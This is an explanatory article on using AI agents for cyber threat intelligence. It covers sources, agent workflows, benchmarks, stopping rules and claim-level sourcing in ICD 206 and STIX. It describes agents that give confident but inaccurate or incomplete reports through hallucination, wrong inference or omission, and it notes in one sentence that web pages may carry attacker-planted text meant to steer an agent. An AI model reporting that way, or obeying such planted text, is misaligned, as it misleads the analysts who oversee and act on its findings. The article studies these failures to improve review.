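# AI agents for gathering threat intelligence: combining sources, finding confident errors and keeping human review effective

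## Threat intelligence and what AI agents do in it

Threat intelligence is assessed information about adversaries, their methods and their targets, used to support decisions. These decisions range from whether to block one network address to where a company should spend next year's security budget. Recorded Future's *2025 State of Threat Intelligence* (2025), a vendor's report, lists better security tools, strategic planning and protection of a business's assets and reputation among the uses. Companies, government agencies and specialist vendors produce threat intelligence about computer networks, while police forces and corporate security departments do comparable work on people and places. Raw data, such as a list of suspicious network addresses, becomes intelligence only when someone judges what it means for a particular organisation.

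Over the past few years, security teams have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps, calls tools such as search engines and databases, and continues until it has an answer. It can go through far more material than an analyst has time to read, but its mistakes are hard to spot because it writes them up as fluently as its correct findings.

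### From a question to a decision

Analysts describe their work as the intelligence cycle, which starts with a question, moves through collection, analysis and release, and ends with feedback that leads to a better question. For example, suppose intruders break into five hospitals in one region over two months, copy patient records and encrypt the servers. The head of security at a sixth hospital wants to know which group is behind the intrusions and whether to block its addresses.

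The analyst first clarifies the question. "Its addresses" could mean the machines from which the intruders logged in or the machines to which they sent the stolen records, and the answer will be much less useful next month than tomorrow morning. During collection, the analyst asks the five hospitals for their logs, looks for government warnings and searches for published accounts of similar attacks. During analysis, the analyst compares this material, decides which parts to believe and writes a judgement, stating how uncertain it is. At release, the judgement goes to the head of security and probably to other hospitals, which may act on it or pass it on. Feedback comes when the head of security reports that one blocked address also carried test results from an outside laboratory. In practice the steps overlap, and analysts often return to collection halfway through writing.

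Working out which addresses to block and who is using them are partly separate tasks. A hospital can block an address without knowing which group uses it, and even if it knows the group, it may still not know which addresses the group is using this week.

### Indicators, behaviour and attribution

An answer to the hospital question would mix different kinds of statements. The most concrete are indicators of compromise (IoCs), which are traces of an attack such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). A firewall can compare traffic with a list of indicators without human judgement. But indicators go stale quickly, because an intruder can give a malicious file a new hash by changing one byte, and can rent a new server in minutes. Many customers of a hosting company may also share one IP address, so blocking an address to stop criminals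 can also cut off a laboratory.

Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer, because attackers find habits harder to replace than servers. Analysts divide behaviour into tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is the attacker's aim at some stage, such as getting into the network, a technique is the means, and a procedure is the particular way one attacker carried out the technique. ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, assigns codes to tactics and techniques so that organisations can describe the same behaviour in the same terms. For example, logging in with a real employee's account is T1078, and encrypting data to disrupt the victim is T1486. But many groups share habits, and T1486 fits almost any ransomware gang, so a match on that code alone is almost no evidence of who attacked the hospitals.

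Attribution is the judgement about which actor carried out an attack. Analysts infer it from overlaps in servers, malware, working hours and choice of victims, and sometimes from a confession or a leak. Logs don't identify the actor, and in many cases nobody ever confirms the attribution. A report can therefore list every network address correctly but name the wrong group.

### Where the material comes from

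The table sets out the main kinds of source and what each could contribute to the hospital case.

| Kind of source | Possible contribution to the hospital question | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases | The flaw in the hospitals' remote-access software | Entries arrive late and rarely identify attackers |
| Government advisories | A warning about a group, with indicators and ATT&CK codes | Agencies often withhold the underlying evidence |
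| Vendor reports | A detailed account of a similar campaign, with a named group | Each vendor sees mainly its own customers and has products to sell |
| Commercial feeds | Addresses and file hashes in a form that machines can read | Stale entries, little context, copying between feeds |
| Criminal forums and marketplaces | An offer to sell access to a hospital network | Boasts, scams and deliberate lies |
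| Internal logs | Connections that the hospital's own systems recorded | Gaps, and no view of anyone else's network |

Only the logs record the hospital's own events directly. Every other source is an account or selection that someone made for their own reasons.

The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each known software flaw an identifier, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), also public, adds details such as severity scores. Flashpoint (2026), a threat intelligence vendor, counted 21,667 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and found working exploit code for 4,015 of them, or 19%. Flashpoint argues that both databases have fallen behind, so teams that wait for official scores overlook flaws that attackers can already use. It sells a faster alternative, so its account of the delay needs independent confirmation. Even a modest delay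 matters to an agent, because a flaw may be dangerous even when a search finds no entry for it.

Criminal forums present the opposite problem, too much material of doubtful value. According to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026), Flashpoint found that infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and browser sessions, infected 11.1 million machines in 2025. They stole 3.3 billion credentials, session cookies and other records, which criminals traded on forums and marketplaces. If the hospital intruders bought a nurse's password there, the sale listing may be the only trace of how they got in. Forum discussion is weaker evidence than a listing. Ian Gray, Flashpoint's vice-president of intelligence, told Help Net Security that the surge in criminals' discussion of AI was a meaningful signal, even though they were not yet widely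 using it in their operations. An agent that treats this discussion as evidence of widespread use would overstate the threat.

Few teams can read all this. Forrester (2025) surveyed 1,541 senior IT and security leaders at large organisations in North America, Europe and Asia Pacific; 61% said their teams had too many threat intelligence feeds, and 60% said a lack of skilled analysts held them back. Google, which sells threat intelligence, hosts the study, but the complaint is common and explains much of the interest in agents.

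### What an agent adds to a script or a chatbot

Security teams automated parts of the cycle long before language models. A script might fetch a feed every hour, remove duplicates and send the remaining addresses to the firewall. It is easy to check because it does the same thing each time, but it cannot handle a source that its programmer did not foresee. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agents in security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe older agents as dependent on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition.

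The simplest kind of chatbot handles free text but takes only one step. It answers a prompt using its training and whatever the user pasted in. An agent works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks each turn into observing the current state, selecting an action, executing it and reasoning over the result to choose the next step. In the hospital case, the agent might carry out the following sequence without anyone having written it in advance. It searches the logs, finds an unfamiliar address and looks it up in a commercial feed. The feed links the address to a ransomware group, so the agent searches for reports about that group, finds a list of its usual techniques and searches the logs for them.

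Memory, perception and tools support the loop. Memory holds what the agent has already searched, which hypotheses failed and what evidence supports the current finding, either in the model's working text or in an outside store. Perception, as Nie and colleagues use the term, turns raw material into text that the model can use, often by summarising long tool output. The available tools determine what the agent can do. An agent with only a search engine can make errors only in what it writes, but one with access to the firewall can also disconnect the laboratory.

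Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and found that some authors use "agent" for a single model with tools, and others for a team of models with separate planners, executors and critics. A buyer therefore learns more from asking whether the model or the programmer chooses the next step than from the label. The review's main conclusion is that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet limited the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable. The review covers security work in general, including penetration testing and software repair, rather than threat intelligence tools in particular, but threat intelligence analysts also need auditability to trace a claim back to its source.

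When an agent chooses its own next step, errors can also compound. Xu and colleagues argue that agents inherit the faults of the underlying models, including hallucination, and that autonomy may amplify them. In the hospital case, for example, if the feed links the address to the wrong group, the agent will use every later search to look for evidence about that group, and there is always some to find for a busy ransomware group.

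### How many teams use agents

Flashpoint published a survey of threat intelligence teams on 13 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 25% of respondents already use agents, 20% are running a pilot, 35% are considering adopting them within 12 to 24 months and 20% have no plans to. Teams that use or are testing agents give them tasks such as retrieving information, ranking alerts, monitoring suspicious traffic and blocking IP addresses. Blocking IP addresses is the second half of the hospital question, and some teams evidently let software do it.

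IT-Online adds that 65% of respondents named alert noise and false positives as a leading problem, and that 55% would want to see time savings or greater analyst reach before investing. It also repeats Flashpoint's claim that 75% of teams "are still evaluating" where agents deliver value. That figure counts everyone outside the 25%, including the fifth of respondents who plan to do nothing.

Neither outlet gives the number of respondents, but it appears to have been small, because every percentage in both accounts is a multiple of five. In a large survey, only about one whole-number percentage in five would be, and the odds against ten or so figures all being multiples of five by chance are about ten million to one. A sample of 20 would always produce this pattern, since each respondent would count for five points. A larger sample would too if Flashpoint rounded to the nearest five. If there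 were 20 respondents, the 25% stands for five teams, and the usual 95% margin around it runs from about 11% to 47%. That margin doesn't account for whether a vendor's contacts resemble other organisations.

Larger surveys ask about different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* covers a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a security start-up, in which 74% said they had deployed agents in their security operations centre, up from 36% in May. Such centres triage alerts, which an agent can do without producing any threat intelligence. Some of this doubling within months may also reflect differences in who answered each time. Ivanti's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* (2026), which draws on more than 1,200 security professionals, reports that 43% of teams use AI to correlate threat intelligence,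 but that figure includes AI of any kind, not just agents. All three companies sell security products. Some teams clearly use agents for threat intelligence, probably a minority, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

The larger polls are more informative about autonomy. Ivanti found that 77% of professionals were at least somewhat comfortable with AI systems acting without human oversight. Yet only 30% of the teams in Strike48's poll let their agents act with high or full autonomy, and in 47% people still carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. One respondent to Flashpoint's survey, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, gave a reason for holding back, saying that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow."

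### Four ways to be wrong

"Confidently wrong" covers several failures with different causes, and a check that catches one can miss the others entirely.

The failure that most people associate with language models is hallucination, in which the model invents information. An agent might write that the intruders used a certain remote-control tool, or cite an advisory with a plausible number, when neither appears in any source.

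Faithful repetition of a false source occurs when an agent accurately reports what a source says, but the source is wrong. For example, a vendor's blog blames the hospital intrusions on the wrong group, and the agent repeats the name with a correct citation. This can also happen with published figures. The article in Help Net Security reports that Flashpoint tracked over 1.5 billion illicit discussions of AI, and that activity peaked at roughly 6 million in December 2025. Twelve months at the peak rate would come to only 72 million. The two figures may count different things, or one may be a mistake. An agent that copied the larger number into a briefing would be quoting the article accurately, even if the number were wrong.

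An agent can make a wrong inference from true statements. Suppose a vendor correctly tied an IP address to a ransomware group last year, and a hospital's logs correctly show a connection from that address last week. If the hosting company leased the address to another customer in between, an agent that concludes the group attacked the hospital will be wrong, even though both of its citations are accurate.

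An agent's report can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. The agent accurately names the group and lists its techniques, but omits a government advisory that a second group uses the same tools. It may never have searched for the advisory, or a summary of a long search result may have left it out. The head of security then sees only the evidence for one group and takes the attribution as settled.

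Comparing each claim with its cited source quickly exposes claims the agent invented. It does not expose false information that the agent copied accurately from a source, and it catches a wrong inference only if the checker asks whether the conclusion follows from the citations. It cannot catch an omission, because there is no claim to compare. A vendor's promise of a low hallucination rate therefore leaves much of the risk unmeasured. Judging an agent by its final answer has a similar gap. Nie and colleagues point out that success at the task does not show whether the agent used its evidence faithfully. For example, the agent may name the right group based on an address that changed hands months ago.

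A confident error is a false or unsupported claim that the agent states with no more doubt than its true ones. If the agent were well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched the share of claims that prove right, the reader would at least know which sentences to check. Without good calibration, the head of security must find the weak claim unaided while resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

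## Building the search: from a question to a draft report

An agent's omissions and repeated falsehoods often begin with what it searches for, which pages it opens and when it stops searching. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps in unusual detail. It covers both the manual procedure of a threat intelligence team at Microsoft, where most of its authors work, and the Threat Research Agent that the team now uses. According to a survey of the team, an analyst typically takes several hours to work through one incident by hand.

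### Narrowing the question and sorting incoming articles

The Threat Research Agent starts from a seed article, a single published account of an incident, but the head of security at the sixth hospital starts with a question: "Who is behind this, and should we block their addresses?" That is too vague to search, but it can be split into three narrower questions. Which groups have attacked hospitals with these tools in the past year? Which addresses did the five hospitals record in the past week? Who else uses those addresses now? Each question specifies a time period and a kind of answer, so a reader can later tell whether the agent answered it.

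At this stage, the agent also has to work out which names refer to the same group, because vendors name groups independently. *CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one adversary that appears in reports as Lazarus, Hidden Cobra and APT38. An agent that searches for one name misses reports that use only the others, and its results don't show that any are missing.

The next step is triage. In Microsoft's procedure, a crawler collects articles, and an analyst or a model accepts or rejects each one and gives the accepted ones a priority score. A score of 1 is the most urgent, and 5 marks a combination that the scheme treats as non-existent. The score comes from a grid that crosses the type of threat with the type of target. Exploitation of a critical flaw scores 1 if the target is a platform or service but 5 if the target is an industry. An article about intruders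 who enter hospitals through a flaw in remote-access software fits both descriptions, so it could score 1 or 5 depending on which target label it gets.

All four models that Chen and colleagues tested accepted more than 90% of the relevant articles, but at least 60% of what they accepted was irrelevant. Accepting too much is defensible, since an analyst can discard an irrelevant article but cannot recover one they never see. However, triage by these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, leaves much of the sorting to later steps.

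### From queries to selected documents

After triage, the Threat Research Agent passes each case through a series of components. Several are language models with different instructions.

| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | The seed article | Search queries |
| Retrieval tools | The queries | Links and text from Bing, Google and proprietary databases |
| Selector | The links | Those that bear on the seed article |
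| Evaluator | The text of the remaining pages | A smaller set worth using |
| Drafting model | That set | A structured draft with citations |
| Verifiers | Indicators, ATT&CK codes and priority scores | Corrections, and a note on whether a database lists each indicator |
| Human expert | The draft and its evidence | Corrections, further questions and feedback for the prompts |

The selector compares pages with the seed article, which works well for adding detail to one incident but less well for the hospital question. If the seed article attributes the incident to one group, an advisory about a second group with the same tools may look irrelevant, and the selector would then drop the one document that casts doubt on the attribution. A designer can reduce this risk by having the research model write some queries from the original question, including at least one that looks for a rival explanation.

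Good queries usually take more than one attempt. The search tool that Cheng and colleagues built returns the number of matching entries along with the results. If too many entries match, the agent adds a required word, and if none match, it tries a synonym. The tool combines search by meaning with search for exact words, because exact search misses paraphrases and search by meaning can miss rare names.

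Chen and colleagues print several of the agent's drafts, which show how it follows links. One draft covers criminals who used about 13,000 hijacked MikroTik routers to send malicious email. The agent started from a news article, found the research post by the security company Infoblox and marked it as the original source, then added two more news sites. It also found that many of the routers had shipped with an administrator account that had a blank password. The human analyst had missed this detail despite reading several articles on the case.

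The experts' comments on two other drafts are more mixed. One reviewer was surprised that the agent took its description of a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access products from a third party, even though its sources included an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A filter for relevance and new information does not, by itself, favour the most authoritative source. Another reviewer found that the agent had pulled "too much" into a draft about the EAGERBEE malware.

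### Extracting facts and writing the draft

The agent extracts indicators, behaviour, dates and names from the selected pages. Security companies have worked on this step for years, and SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes how the company uses language models to turn threat reports into structured data. A file hash has a fixed format, so pattern matching can find it, but a match does not establish what the string identifies. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model mistook a software revision identifier for the hash of a malicious file because the two look alike.

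Cheng and colleagues divide the work accordingly. Their system finds identifiers by pattern matching and uses a language model only for information that appears solely in the prose. They report that cheaper models mostly miss items and rarely invent them, which would make a cheap model safe for extraction. Their figures support this for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for gpt-5.4-nano, the smallest model they tried. It found 71% of the entities in the reports, and 31% of what it returned was wrong, compared with 87% and 15% for gpt-5.4.

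The drafting model then fills in a template. The Threat Research Agent's template has fields for the root cause, the actor, the victims, the dates, the ATT&CK codes (each with a confidence label and a justification), the impact, the recommended measures and the indicators. A template makes drafts easy to compare, and one of Microsoft's analysts liked having all the pieces in one place. But the fields may not follow from each other. In the router case, the draft gives the root cause as faulty email settings at about 20,000 domains, which let any server send mail in their name, and it also mentions the blank passwords. The five recommendations come from a ready-made list for botnets, and all of them protect people who receive or open malicious files. They include no advice for domain owners to correct the setting or for router owners to choose a password.

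### Checking the draft against databases

The verifiers look up indicators in VirusTotal, a service that collects files and addresses along with the verdicts of many antivirus products. The verifier confirmed one of the four file hashes in the Ivanti draft and marked the other three as absent from the database. It left those three in the draft, which seems right, because their source was published on the day Ivanti disclosed the attacks and the database may not have added them yet. A match shows only that someone has reported a file or address as malicious. The hospital would still not know whether its own intruders used the address, or whether a laboratory now shares it.

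Checking codes against a catalogue has a similar limit. The system that Cheng and colleagues built rejects any ATT&CK code that is not in the catalogue, but it can still assign a real code that does not fit the text. With gpt-5.4, 75% of the codes it assigned to passages in vendor reports were correct.

The organisation can also check its own records to see whether the threat has reached it. Xu and colleagues describe systems that join a local knowledge base to the public vulnerability databases for this purpose. *Threat Research Agent*, Query's documentation for an unrelated product of the same name, describes an agent that takes web addresses or text from the user and extracts indicators and techniques. Query advises customers to connect it to their endpoint and log systems so that they can search for those indicators and techniques. Such documentation explains what a product is for, but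 a buyer needs separate evidence of how well it works.

Some of that evidence exists for Microsoft's agent. Chen and colleagues support their account of its daily use with comments from reviewers, most of them favourable, and give no count of hours saved. On their benchmark, the agent raised the precision of extracted indicators by roughly two to five percentage points, but with GPT-4o it took about four times as long.

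### A fixed workflow or a free agent

In the Threat Research Agent, the designers set the order of the steps and the models make choices within them. A freer agent chooses which tool to use next. Fixing the order lets designers predict the cost, limit what each step may do and see afterwards which step failed.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a mostly fixed workflow at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The workflow judges security alerts, a narrower task than gathering threat intelligence but one that uses a similar loop. They invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" about a web server, and took 30 minutes of logs from a public dataset. One set of logs covers an attack in which an intruder probed the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in, and the other covers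 a quiet period on the same server.

The workflow begins with a standard query that counts events and lists the most frequent alerts and addresses. An investigator model receives this overview and the alert, and returns a plan with up to four predefined queries, an optional query of its own and a compulsory keyword search. Ordinary code runs the plan within limits that include a fixed time window, read-only access and at most five rows per database query. A summary model condenses the results. A verdict model, which receives only the summary, classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round. For comparison, the researchers gave the verdict model only the alert and the overview. They ran each of four models 100 times in each condition.

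| Model | Attack logs, overview only | Attack logs, full workflow | Quiet logs, full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% uncertain, 1% benign | 94% malicious, 6% uncertain | 89% benign, 10% uncertain, 1% malicious |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% benign | 81% malicious, 15% uncertain, 4% benign | 52% benign, 48% uncertain |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% uncertain | 100% malicious | 100% uncertain |
| Qwen3 30B | 65% uncertain, 35% benign | 95% malicious, 3% benign, 2% uncertain | 85% benign, 14% uncertain, 1% malicious |

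Given only the overview, no model ever recognised the attack. Inside the workflow, they recognised it in 93% of runs on average. Only the workflow could query the logs, so the gain mixes the effect of structure with the effect of evidence. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributed the gain almost entirely to structure, on the mistaken ground that both versions had the same data. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test a model with the same access to the logs but no prescribed steps. The zero is also less damning than it sounds, because the paper's results show that two of the models almost always answered "uncertain", which was sensible when the overview didn't contain the answer. The paper's text is inconsistent with these results, as it says that all the models called the attack benign.

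The workflow was also tested on only one attack scenario. Repeating a run 100 times measures how consistently a model handles that scenario, not how it would handle another. The things the investigator was told to look for included repeated login failures and probing, which were the main signs of this attack. On the quiet logs, GPT-5-mini asked for a second round in 98 of 100 runs and still called every case uncertain. Eilertsen and colleagues reasonably argue that uncertainty is preferable to a wrong verdict, but most alerts in practice are false, so a security team using that model would have to review nearly all of them by hand and would save little time.

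A fixed workflow also cannot take steps its designers left out. The Oslo system, for example, cannot widen its time window, and the researchers list this ability as a future improvement. If the intruder had broken in an hour before the alert and then gone quiet, the workflow would have searched the wrong half hour and still returned a verdict.

Written advice is a compromise, because it guides the agent without fixing its steps. Cheng and colleagues gave an agent up to 20 steps to answer questions from a threat intelligence benchmark. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. With gpt-5.4 and ordinary file search, the agent scored 0.610. Adding a short written procedure, with rules such as settling names before searching, raised the score to 0.672. Specialised search tools alone raised it to 0.746, and the tools and procedure together raised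 it to 0.829. Microsoft found something similar on CTI-REALM, its benchmark for writing rules that detect attacks, where tips written by people closed about a third of the gap between a smaller model and a much larger one. Analysts may therefore be able to improve an agent with little effort by writing down how they work, whichever model the agent uses.

### One agent or several

Many designs give each role to a separate agent. *IntelForge* (Tarshish, Hodisan and Shabtai, 2025) divides the work among agents that extract names and indicators, retrieve outside sources, score them, write the report and evaluate it. The system's ranking of sources came closer to human experts' rankings than those of single language models did. This is evidence about choosing sources, but it does not show whether the finished reports are more accurate, or whether several agents do better than one agent that goes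 through the same steps in turn.

The main argument for giving agents separate roles is that a second agent can catch an early mistake before the first one builds on it. The survey *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes a verifier that tests whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. But it also lists failures that occur only when agents work together. Agents may keep asking each other for clarification and never finish, and one agent's mistake spreads faster once another has approved it.

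How much a verifier catches depends on how far it differs from the agent it checks. In the Oslo experiment, the investigator, summary and verdict components were the same model with different prompts, so they probably shared many blind spots. The verdict component also saw only the summary, so it could not notice evidence the summary had left out. A plain database lookup, or a verifier that can open the original pages, is a more independent check than asking the same model about the same text again.

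### A curated store or a live search

An agent can search the open web or a store of documents that someone has selected and organised. *LLM-powered threat intelligence* (Alhuzali, 2025) describes RAGIntel, which uses a store built only from ATT&CK, including entries on 163 attack groups and 826 pieces of software. RAGIntel uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. It splits each page into large passages for context and smaller ones for precision, searches by meaning and by keyword, and narrows the ten best documents to three before the model answers. Alhuzali cuts the list partly because earlier research found that models make poor use of relevant text in the middle of a long prompt.

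On 339 questions about attacks, RAGIntel performed about as well as language models without its ATT&CK store, possibly because ATT&CK is public and the models had already learned much of it. If so, retrieval would help most with recent, private or obscure material, and a store built only from ATT&CK contains little of that. Even where retrieval does not improve accuracy, it gives a reviewer a passage to check.

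How the store is organised can matter as much as what it contains. Cheng and colleagues compared agents with access to the same documents. One searched them as plain files, while the other used a store that had resolved the groups' aliases and turned the official cross-references between catalogues into links it could follow. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.745 with the organised store and the written procedure, while gpt-5.4 scored 0.610 with plain files. Most of the gain came from questions whose answer is an official cross-reference, such as which type of weakness underlies a known flaw. gpt-5.4 barely improved on tasks that combine several vendors' reports, and the hospital question is mostly that kind of task. Some of the same researchers wrote the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

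A store is only as current as its last update, and its builders must decide in advance what will matter. Cheng and colleagues worked from fixed copies of the catalogues and 321 report summaries. A live search can find a warning published this morning, but the same query may return different pages tomorrow, and some of those pages may carry text that an attacker planted to steer the agent. In a case like the hospitals', an agent needs both. It can use the store to settle names, techniques and known flaws, and use the live search to find what has happened since the last update, saving a copy of every page it relies on.

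### Cloud or local models

A model in the cloud is easy to set up, but everything in the prompt goes to another company. For a hospital, that may include internal addresses, the names of staff whose accounts the intruders used, and the fact that it is investigating at all. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and found disagreement on this point. Early systems relied on commercial services, while later work on policing and military intelligence argued for models that run on an organisation's own machines. Palmieri and colleagues also cite a ruling by Italy's data protection authority that cloud processing lacked a valid legal basis for some uses of personal data. They conclude that the choice depends on how sensitive the data is and what the law allows.

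Cost no longer needs to determine whether a small model runs in the cloud or locally. Eilertsen and colleagues paid under $10 for 100 runs of each cloud model, and completed 100 runs of each local model in under an hour on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Qwen3, one of the local models, performed about as well as Claude 3 Haiku on both sets of logs, although Claude 3 Haiku was already an old, inexpensive model. Cheng and colleagues improved results by using a well-organised store, which also suggests that a small local model could do more than its size implies, but they tested only commercial models.

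An agent that uses a local model can still expose an investigation through its searches. A query to a public search engine or an outside database can reveal an internal address, just as a prompt to a hosted model can. An organisation that chooses a local model for confidentiality therefore also has to decide which terms the agent may include in external searches.

### When to stop

A free agent and a fixed workflow that can repeat a step both need a rule for ending the search. The simplest rule is a cap, such as the two rounds in the Oslo experiment or the 20 steps that Cheng and colleagues allowed. A cap guarantees that the search ends and limits its cost, but reaching it doesn't mean the agent has found enough.

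Microsoft's analysts follow a different rule and stop when further searches no longer add anything of substance. Chen and colleagues give no equivalent rule for their agent, and their benchmark shows how much models differ when they are free to stop. Each model had to find further pages about 55 incidents. Counting the seed article, GPT-4o processed an average of 6.22 pages per incident, while a version of GPT-4o-mini that Microsoft had fine-tuned on security data processed 1.25. The smaller model opened only about 14 pages beyond the seeds in the whole test. Another model rated about 12 of those pages as containing new information, so there was evidently more to find when the smaller model stopped.

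Chen and colleagues suggest that the further training may have taught such models enough about the incidents to make searching less necessary. If so, the agent relied on memory instead of pages. Memory gives a reviewer no link to follow and stops at the date of the training data. Running time would not have revealed the difference, because the full-size GPT-4o with the same kind of training took about twice as long per incident as the ordinary version while processing less than a third as many pages. Models of late 2026 may well search more persistently, and a buyer can check this as easily as Chen and colleagues did, by counting the pages a system opens.

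However, Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of tool calls rose, for every model and both kinds of search. They conclude that a long run of calls is a sign that the agent could not resolve the question. The finding does not show that stopping sooner would have helped, because hard questions lead to more calls. But it suggests passing a case to a person once the number of calls is well above normal.

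The analysts' rule can also fail when an agent follows it literally. Suppose the agent investigating the hospitals reads a vendor's post that names one group, then three news articles based on that post. The third article adds nothing, so the agent stops and fills in the template. The draft has an actor, techniques, indicators and four citations, and it looks just like the product of a thorough search. But all four citations trace back to one post, and the agent never searched for government advisories or for other groups that use the same tools. A better rule would require the agent to try each relevant kind of source and at least one rival explanation before it could stop for lack of new results.

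The reader also needs to see how far the search went. The router draft lists the victims' organisation, industry and location as "Not specified", which could mean that no source identifies them or that the agent never looked. A short search record attached to the draft would show which, by listing the queries (including those that returned nothing), the kinds of source the agent did not reach, and the rule that ended the search.

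## Recording, grading and linking sources

Four citations in the hospital case's draft all traced back to one vendor's post. Unless the agent had recorded where each claim came from as it read, a reviewer could discover this only by opening every page and following its links. Palmieri and colleagues write that finished intelligence should have a traceable source for every claim, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources, and an analyst's review for errors. None of the studies they reviewed showed a language-model system that did all of this.

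### What to record for each claim

US intelligence agencies have worked under written sourcing rules since at least 2007. The later version, Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It requires a numbered citation wherever a judgement depends on a source, giving the originator, title, date, page and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve the source. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. They also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access to events, its motives and possible deception. They note when the information is much older than the publication, for example when a blog post from this month lists an IP address from last year. If a source is a web page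 that may change, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year.

An agent should also record the exact passage it relied on, because a page number doesn't show the reviewer which sentence the agent used. It should also record whether the claim is an observation or an inference. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) lists separating facts from interpretations among the standing recommendations to intelligence officers.

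Suppose Vendor B, a security company, investigated the intrusion at one of the five hospitals and published a post blaming Group A, a ransomware group. One of the agent's records might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Group A used the server at 203.0.113.7 in August 2026 |
| Supporting passage | "Malware that contacted 203.0.113.7 in August shares settings with Group A's tools, so we attribute the server to Group A." |
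| Address | Link to the post, ninth paragraph; saved copy 14 |
| Publisher | Vendor B |
| Published | 8 September 2026 |
| Retrieved | 2 October 2026 |
| Original source | Vendor B's investigation at one hospital |
| Observation or inference | Inference by Vendor B from shared malware settings |
| Grade | B3 (source usually reliable, claim possibly true) |

The quoted sentence also contains an observation, that malware contacted the server in August, which needs its own record. If Vendor B later withdraws the attribution, the sixth hospital can drop that claim and keep the observation, which matters more for blocking.

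The original source will often be missing. ICD 206 directs agencies to remove sourcing information from products intended for public release. An agent that reads such a product should record the original source as "not disclosed" rather than treat the agency as that source. ODNI has since issued ICS 206-01, a further standard for citing public and commercial data. ODNI said the growth of such data and the increasing usefulness of AI made an update necessary, in an explanation quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

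Structured citations also let collectors analyse how often analysts use the data collectors gather, according to a technical specification from ODNI. A security team with too many feeds could count how often each one is cited to decide which to cancel.

### The same record in STIX

Security tools exchange threat data in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format maintained by the standards body OASIS. STIX represents groups, malware and servers as objects, and the links between them as relationships. It uses the term "intrusion set" for behaviour and resources that analysts believe belong to one organisation. In version 2.1, with identifiers and some compulsory fields shortened or left out, the record looks like this.

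```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "relationship_type": "uses",
  "source_ref": "intrusion-set--group-a",
  "target_ref": "infrastructure--server-1",
  "start_time": "2026-08-01T00:00:00Z",
  "stop_time": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 50,
  "external_references": [{
    "source_name": "Vendor B",
    "description": "Supporting passage, ninth paragraph",
    "url": "address of the post"
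  }],
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--claim-record": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "published": "2026-09-08",
      "retrieved": "2026-10-02",
      "original_source": "Vendor B's investigation at one hospital",
      "basis": "inference",
      "source_reliability": "B"
    }
  }
}
```

The fields under "extensions" are additions to the STIX standard, which has no relationship fields for the retrieval date, the original source, the basis of the claim or the reliability of the source. Another hospital's software may ignore an extension it doesn't recognise. That hospital's analysts would then see an attribution, a confidence of 50 and a link, but not how Vendor B reached its conclusion. Repeating those details in the plain-text description is clumsy but safer.

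SentinelOne recommends STIX for organisations that share data with others, but uses its own simpler format for internal analysis. It found that the wording of field names changed how accurately models filled them in, so a team that designs its own fields should test the wording.

### Extracting the fields from reports

Filling in such fields by hand is slow. In tests by SentinelLabs, SentinelOne's research group, human analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report to pick out the indicators and describe how the attackers had used them. Five language models averaged about 3.3 minutes, roughly 12 times as fast. SentinelOne reports a speed-up of more than 18 times, probably because it averaged the models' individual speed-ups. Neither figure includes the time a person would need to check the output.

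SentinelLabs scored two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1) against 343 indicators and 1,859 labelled details. It calls the results preliminary, and all five models now have stronger successors. One of the details was whether the attackers owned a server or had broken into someone else's. A hospital can block the whole server if the attackers own it, but if it is a laboratory's hijacked website, the hospital would do better to block only the malicious pages.

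The models had instructions to use explicit or strongly implied evidence, ignore weak hints and enter "None" if nothing supported a value. This separates what a report states from what the model infers from it. But the report may itself contain the vendor's inferences, so a model can accurately copy "we attribute the server to Group A" and still pass on a guess.

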